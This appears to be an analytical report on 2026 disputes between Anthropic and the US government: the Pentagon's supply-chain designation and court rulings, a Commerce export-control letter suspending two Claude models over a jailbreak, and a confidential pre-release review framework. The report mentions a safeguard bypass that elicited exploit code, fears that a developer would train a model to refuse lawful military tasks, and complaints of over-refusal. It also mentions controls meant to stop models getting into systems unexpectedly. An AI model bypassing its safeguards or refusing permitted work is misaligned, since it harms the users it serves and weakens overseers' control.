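The government's case is stronger without the claim about access during operations. During training, a developer shapes what a model will and won't do, and nobody can inspect a finished model to find everything it has learned. Anthropic had serious moral objections to some lawful military uses. It might train a later Claude to avoid them, and the Pentagon might find out only when the model failed during an operation. Testing would catch some failures, but not those that depend on circumstances the testers hadn't anticipated.

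On this view, Anthropic's honesty does not matter, because a commander whose software stops working is in the same trouble whether its maker is a saboteur or a company with sincere principles. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own.

Declining to buy Claude might not be enough either, because contractors could build it into products they sell to the Pentagon. Michael made this point on television in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that weapons makers are a large part of the Pentagon's supply chain and that Anthropic's terms would stop them from using Claude for weapons development.

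The argument also applies to other developers, which weakens it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Officials' behaviour also makes it hard to believe they were very afraid. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and the Pentagon kept using the company's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The continued use is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an army can't replace software overnight and may have to rely on a supplier it distrusts.

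### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. They weighed Anthropic's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the text of their order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But they thought the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports, and agreed to hear it quickly.

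At the May hearing, the court seemed sceptical that Anthropic could block the designation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government can decline to buy a product it dislikes.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". It concluded that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage Anthropic later quoted back to the court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under this reading, training Claude in a way that limits what the military can do with it counted as manipulation,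 even though Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery. ITHome, citing Bloomberg, reports that Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

This is a very broad reading. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and software companies commonly restrict how customers use their products. Mondaq warns that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contract terms could now count as manipulation if they might deny the government a function. According to National Law Review, officials could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

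The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures before excluding Anthropic. It called this harmless error because hearing from the company would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It also found that no milder measures were available. It rejected the retaliation claim because it concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public campaigning on AI safety, had prompted the designation.

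Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

### How the same facts produced opposite results

Most of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. The Washington judges said that section 4713 was broader than section 3252, so a company that was clearly not an adversary could still be a risk under section 4713. They did not say that Lin had misread section 3252.

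The broader reading also affects how much the missing notice mattered. A short technical explanation would have removed the danger if it was that Anthropic could switch Claude off in wartime, but not if it was that Anthropic trains its own limits into Claude. Even so, the majority's confidence is hard to reconcile with Hesai's case, in which other judges of the same court refused in August to assume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference. Anthropic might have offered a safeguard instead of disputing the facts, and Michael's "very close" email suggests that officials were willing to listen.

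The courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. Lin reviewed the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors. Those are hard to explain as precautions, since an agency with no military role faces no battlefield risk from Claude. The Washington case concerned a narrower procurement order, which looks much more like an ordinary security measure.

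Each court has good evidence for its view of the motive. Hegseth made his threat over a contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and this supports the Washington majority. But Amodei had been arguing for limits in essays and interviews since January, and Michael's memorandum gave hostile publicity as a reason. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic, but not why the government went so far beyond replacing it, which Lin's account explains more convincingly.

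### Customers, contractors and other officials

Before Lin's injunction, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking for ways to drop it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. Several law firms advised contractors to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

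TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic. In California, trade associations told Lin about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Contractors also had a practical problem because some had already used Claude to build things they were selling to the government.

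Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The company had an interest in a high figure, and the injunction prevented a proper test of the estimate. Its wider business survived. On 19 November the company listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

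After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its contracts. It had already asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. The prohibition applies only to work on the contract in question, so a contractor may still use Claude elsewhere, such as in its accounts department. But it must make a reasonable inquiry before promising that Claude is not involved, and some firms may find it easier to ban the software everywhere.

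Outside court, Anthropic helped other parts of the government. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a model good at finding software flaws, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed officials before the release, gave government partners access, and paid for some of the work. Ten days later Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. By then the National Security Agency had reportedly started using the model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

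Anthropic had something American officials wanted more than anything Kaspersky or Huawei ever had. This gave it a way to keep talking to the government, but the Pentagon did not withdraw the designation, and two of Anthropic's models still went offline in June because of a separate export control letter.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also said the ruling ignored the law's notice requirements, the court's own due process decisions and plain evidence of retaliation.

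The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court to settle, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That is surprising, because both law firms and trade groups expect the ruling to affect other suppliers.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These reversals are encouraging for Anthropic, but they don't show how often the court let such rulings stand. Also on 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and cited the September ruling as confirmation.

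## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models without explaining why?

Anthropic switched off both models within hours, objected in public and then negotiated. The government lifted the restriction after 18 days, by which time the company had added a safeguard and made promises about future models. The dispute overlapped with Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon but was legally separate from them.

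The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying system. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that redirected many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

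| Date (2026, Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic to withdraw them | One unnamed source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic; reporters later saw the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Fable 5 stops working | A customer's log |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts object | Open letter |
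| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department | Company spokesperson |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for the legal and factual basis | Published letter |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government | Court filing |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Letter seen by reporters |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | Letter seen by reporters; Anthropic |
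| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

### The afternoon of 12 June

A *Financial Times* report in The Irish Times says the administration had access to Mythos for several weeks before the release, and that several officials worried about attacks on critical infrastructure such as the financial system. They did not stop the release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for inspecting models early, but it gave the government no power to block one. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved Fable 5 for deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

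The account of the ultimatum also relies on an unnamed source quoted by Axios, whose report Daily Sabah relayed. Officials reportedly contacted Anthropic at 1 pm, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The source said "we immediately sought to understand" the threat, so they probably worked for Anthropic.

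The letter came almost four and a half hours after that first contact. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, unless they were permanent residents.

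The reported 90 minutes ran from the first contact, although some later accounts say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. Willison's access ended at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

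### What the government withheld

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which came out that evening, said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter did cite an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. But he gave no facts to support this and did not explain what those users might do with the models.

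Anthropic said officials had given it "only" verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. So on 12 June Anthropic had probably seen the main evidence, but had to infer that the government was relying on it.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the report with officials and with Amazon, whose researchers had written it. Anthropic therefore did see the evidence about the jailbreak, though late, and none of it seems to have been classified. Kaspersky never got to see the classified annex, and WuXi, the drug company on the Pentagon's military list, had to sue to learn what the Pentagon had got wrong.

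The government has not published its own assessment of the risk, or any evidence that a foreign military was trying to use the models. Customers knew even less than Anthropic, because the Commerce Department did not publish the letter. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after the models went offline.

### The government's account

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer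 model over safety".

He also said the administration was "frankly bewildered" that Anthropic had resisted safety requests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from an unnamed senior official, who said the company's response to the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust.

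The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act or asked what it was supposed to fix. Both accounts could describe the same conversation. If officials wanted the model offline within 90 minutes, a request for technical details would have looked to them like a refusal, especially if they thought the partner's demonstration was sufficient evidence. No public record of the conversation settles the disagreement.

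Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He did not describe what CAISI had found before 12 June.

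Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly made the phone call. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that his conversations with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials had triggered the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

Amazon's research is better established than Jassy's role, because Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names Amazon as the source of the report. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so it had good reasons not to raise a frivolous alarm. It also sells its own AI models, though nothing public suggests that this rivalry influenced the report.

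### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. It says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. If so, the jailbreak would have given a Chinese intelligence officer little he could not already get from a Chinese company.

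These are Anthropic's own tests, and its account became less favourable to the company over time. Its 12 June statement said only that the technique had identified minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until its 30 June account.

Officials also had a reasonable worry about a risk that these tests don't rule out. Even if Amazon's method produced only minor results, it showed that the safeguards could be bypassed. The underlying system could do far more dangerous things, and nobody could be sure within a few hours that a variation on the method would not reach them. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later persuasive.

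The argument for acting first is strongest for a short suspension and weakens with each day of testing. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers eventually tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the letter had treated as inadequate. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

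### Why everyone lost access

The letter left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too. It said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that customers sign up for an AI service with little more than an email address, do not state their nationality, and can disguise their location with cheap software.

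Anthropic might have kept serving a few American organisations that could vouch for their staff, though the government's later concession suggests that even this would have been awkward. The text of the letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows that when Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it also exempted their foreign employees. Commerce evidently did not expect those organisations to sort their staff by nationality.

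Switching off the models for everyone also made the order much more visible. It gave American customers a reason to complain, because they lost access to Fable 5. TikTok had gained from a similar effect when it shut itself down in January 2025, but there is no evidence that Anthropic intended this effect.

Anthropic published its objections on the day it complied. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and said that requiring every developer to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases by the leading developers. That is probably an exaggeration, since a developer could patch and re-release its model, as Anthropic soon did. But every developer's safeguards have gaps, and the letter gave no indication of how large a gap would be acceptable.

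Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay that month, provided that it was based on outside assessments and included protections against favouritism. This made the company's position more credible than a general complaint about regulation, and still allowed it to cooperate.

### The negotiation and the terms

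Within days the company's tone softened. Its technical staff reportedly dealt with officials almost daily, and co-founder Tom Brown talked to Lutnick. By 23 June a spokesperson was calling the company "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter.

Security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe were among those who signed the 14 June open letter. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published in 2026, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for answers to three questions by 26 June: whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had shown Anthropic their evidence, and what it would take to lift the controls.

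Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5 that day, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Commerce could choose who used Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on its safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

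Lutnick's letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to detect and address security risks in the models
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

In its own announcement, Anthropic described broader plans to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, tell the government about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. The company had already worked with US officials on testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much it offered only because of the letter.

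The promises about future models may prove to be the most important part of the bargain, because the exact terms are undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm also notes that Lutnick addressed the letter to Brown rather than Amodei, whom the administration had often attacked.

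Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing about whether one finding was minor. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, so the company had an interest in including that measure.

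Safeguards worked here after failing for Kaspersky and TikTok, mainly because the government complained about something engineers could change and test. Anthropic also needed to know what the complaint was. If officials had kept the Amazon report from the company, it might have spent those two weeks strengthening the wrong safeguard.

The government had its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban on a leading American model could damage confidence in the whole US industry. By September, relations with the Commerce Department were good enough for Lutnick to say "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

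### Doubts about the legal basis

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Using one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a particular AI model was new.

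Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter also required a licence for Canadians and Danes. Officials could argue that a Russian agent could evade a narrower ban by posing as a Dane, but the letter did not include this argument.

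The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed the act requires. Kessler later said no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. He was describing the general procedure for these letters, so his answer does not establish whether this provision required more.

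More fundamentally, a customer who uses a model over the internet may not be receiving an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's source code or weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

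The government has two possible replies:

- A foreign rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exempt finished programs.
- Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone to build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any such answers.

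The government's position is much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein considers the overall legal framework at least plausible, and more plausible than the Pentagon's designation. No court is known to have ruled on the framework.

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. It is unclear how the case ended.

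Anthropic was not a party to the suit and is not known to have filed its own over the letter. Suing might not have been slower, since the company had won its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing in March. But that case relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from review under it. Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Even if Anthropic had won, officials would still have been worried about the jailbreak and could have tried another legal route.

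### The costs

Customers lost the two newest models but could still use Anthropic's others. This was mostly an annoyance for people who used the models through chat. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find every place the software called it and choose a replacement, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned. Spencer Fane notes that the suspension lasted longer than the brief outages customers are usually compensated for, but perhaps not long enough to let them cancel their contracts.

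For two weeks, the order also stopped organisations from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software, which gave attackers with other tools more time to find the same flaws first.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of its losses. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, before it released either model, so the order threatened its growth more than its existing business. The order came at a bad time for the company, which had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

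When Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it was worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about programming. Anthropic had said in advance that some routine programming tasks would go to Opus 4.8. The biology complaints are harder to connect to the settlement, because the new classifier dealt with cybersecurity and Fable 5 already had biology safeguards at launch. Users also objected to paying extra after a limited amount of use, but that was a commercial decision.

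### Access rather than training

The June letter did not order Anthropic to stop training models. American employees could keep working on both models and their successors, and the company could keep selling its older models. The ban on foreign staff came closest to interfering with research. Rozenshtein thought it might shut out some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards, but Anthropic has not said how many employees the ban affected or what work they had to stop.

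Compliance was also unusually easy to check and to reverse. Willison could tell from his own computer when Fable 5 went offline, whereas a customer cannot see whether a company has stopped training a model in its data centre. Anthropic began restoring the service within a day of Commerce lifting the controls.

Anthropic also expected a short interruption. It obeyed an order it considered wrong while telling customers that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible. This is good evidence that a large American developer will comply quickly when it faces criminal penalties and thinks it can negotiate an end to the order. It is much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to an order with no obvious end, or one that a new classifier could not satisfy.

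Officials thought the letter had worked. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau can restrict a model's spread if they skip the voluntary early inspection scheme, S&P Global reports.

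## Why do AI developers accept rules they cannot publish?

AI developers probably accept these rules mostly because refusing looks risky and cooperating has required fairly little of them so far. In the summer of 2026, the leading American developers agreed to a framework that lets the government review their most capable models before release. No law requires them to take part, and the White House has kept its text private.

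Kaspersky and Huawei discovered that a government was relying on evidence they couldn't see, whereas an AI developer that joins this review agrees in advance to a test whose scoring is classified.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had planned to sign a broader draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Officials had also considered compulsory testing. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to have the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments.

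*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, rather than from the public release as press accounts usually do, so the public may have to wait longer. Just Security points out that the order doesn't say what the 30 days are for, though press reports suggest that officials will look for vulnerabilities.

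The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because other clauses preserve agencies' existing powers and prevent anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models that same month under export law without obviously breaching the order.

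### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post reproduced in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

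Gold describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI itself announced only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean it sent officials a list.

The full launch came on 9 July, 13 days late. Axios had reported the day before that the administration had approved it. But Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House said that week it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Both accounts could be accurate if officials simply stopped asking OpenAI to wait, which would have nearly the same effect on a company's launch decision as approval.

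It is unclear what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the vetting system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Still, OpenAI probably lost less than Anthropic did in June, because few customers could have built a product on an unreleased model.

### What is known about the framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials presented it on 4 August to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop*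 (2026) of 9 September, so even the companies that have seen the rules are largely working from memory.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Citing them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models, whose weights are not released, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. The framework apparently defines neither condition, and one source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

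The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and by its own terms does not restrict them after release. This may change, since officials told the meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If she is right, the review could be expensive for companies that use unreleased models in their own work. Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for launch, so the review should barely affect training.

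Several agencies share the work. Much of the industry would rather deal with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because of its technical expertise. But CNN reports that the White House told the centre to delete its May announcement of agreements with three AI companies and to stop communicating with the public. By November, officials had asked staff at the renamed centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

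A developer that declines to take part in the White House's testing framework faces no known formal penalty, but it would have to worry about receiving a letter like Anthropic's. That is why the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Cooperating doesn't guarantee protection from restrictions either, since the government had reportedly had access to Mythos for weeks before it restricted Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has declined, because neither the companies nor the government must say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

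The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, listed what the public didn't know about it. By 4 December, there were no reports that the framework had been published.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate agreement with Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. That gave the companies a reason to help shape the commitments early.

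On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, as CNA reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

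A company can plan for these duties, which it couldn't do for an order that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. But the milestones require nothing of the government. The companies know more about what officials expect of them, but they have learned little about what would lead officials to restrict a model.

### Why the companies go along with it

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the June letter, which suggests that it feared a worse order. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the framework discussions who said that companies take part to be in the government's "good graces".

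Fear of another such letter can't explain why the cooperation began, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing partnerships with the government from 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The day before, reports had emerged that the administration might require clearance for new models. The companies must have been negotiating before those reports appeared, but they may have expected compulsory rules.

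Government contracts are another plausible motive. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other companies have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that developers may have little choice but to participate if officials come to expect it of contractors. There is no public evidence that officials have made participation a condition of contracts. This motive also fits Anthropic poorly, because the company participates even though the Pentagon excludes it from contracts. Anthropic may hope to return, but a company that cared mainly about military sales would have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February.

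Large developers may also gain an advantage over smaller ones, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Campus Technology adds that big companies already have the security teams and government contacts for a classified review. But benefiting from the review doesn't prove that they joined for that reason. The review also creates burdens that fall mainly on large developers. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

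The weakest explanation is that companies cooperated to protect a planned stock market listing. Anthropic filed to sell shares in June and listed them in November, and another sudden restriction in between could have disrupted the sale. But there is no public evidence that any company cooperated for this reason, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had already been listed for years.

Finally, the developers may think that the government should test powerful models. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, for testing and called the process "productive". He told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. A company that feared the government would say much the same, so the 2024 partnerships are better evidence of sincerity because they came before the government had restricted any American model. A developer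 can also support testing but dislike the secrecy, and OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 process suggests that it at least objects to how officials handled the testing.

Belief in testing, together with a wish for good relations, seems the best explanation of why developers first opened their models to officials. Fear explains better why OpenAI held back a launch it had planned. More evidence could change this assessment:

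| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a worse order | Developers offer less access after a court limits Commerce's powers over AI models | They offer the same access after such a ruling |
| Government contracts | Companies with large federal sales give officials more access than others do | Companies with few federal sales cooperate just as much |
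| Advantage over smaller rivals | Comments on the draft ask for duties that small companies can't afford | Comments ask for publication or help for small companies |
| Public listings | A developer cooperates less once it has sold its shares | Its behaviour doesn't change after the sale |
| Agreement with the safety aim | Developers submit models they don't plan to release, or delay launches without a request | They do the minimum and resist fixing what reviewers find |

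### The critics and the administration's reply

In a letter of 3 August, a group of Democratic senators complained about the uncertainty. Gioino (2026) reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, criticised an "unfocused, ad hoc approach to AI". Senate Democrats claimed that this approach was driving American companies to cheaper Chinese models, which is hard to establish because the lower price is reason enough to switch. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee the most advanced models, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place that oversight in a civilian-led federal framework.

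The administration has critics on the right too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Stan reports that a coalition from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

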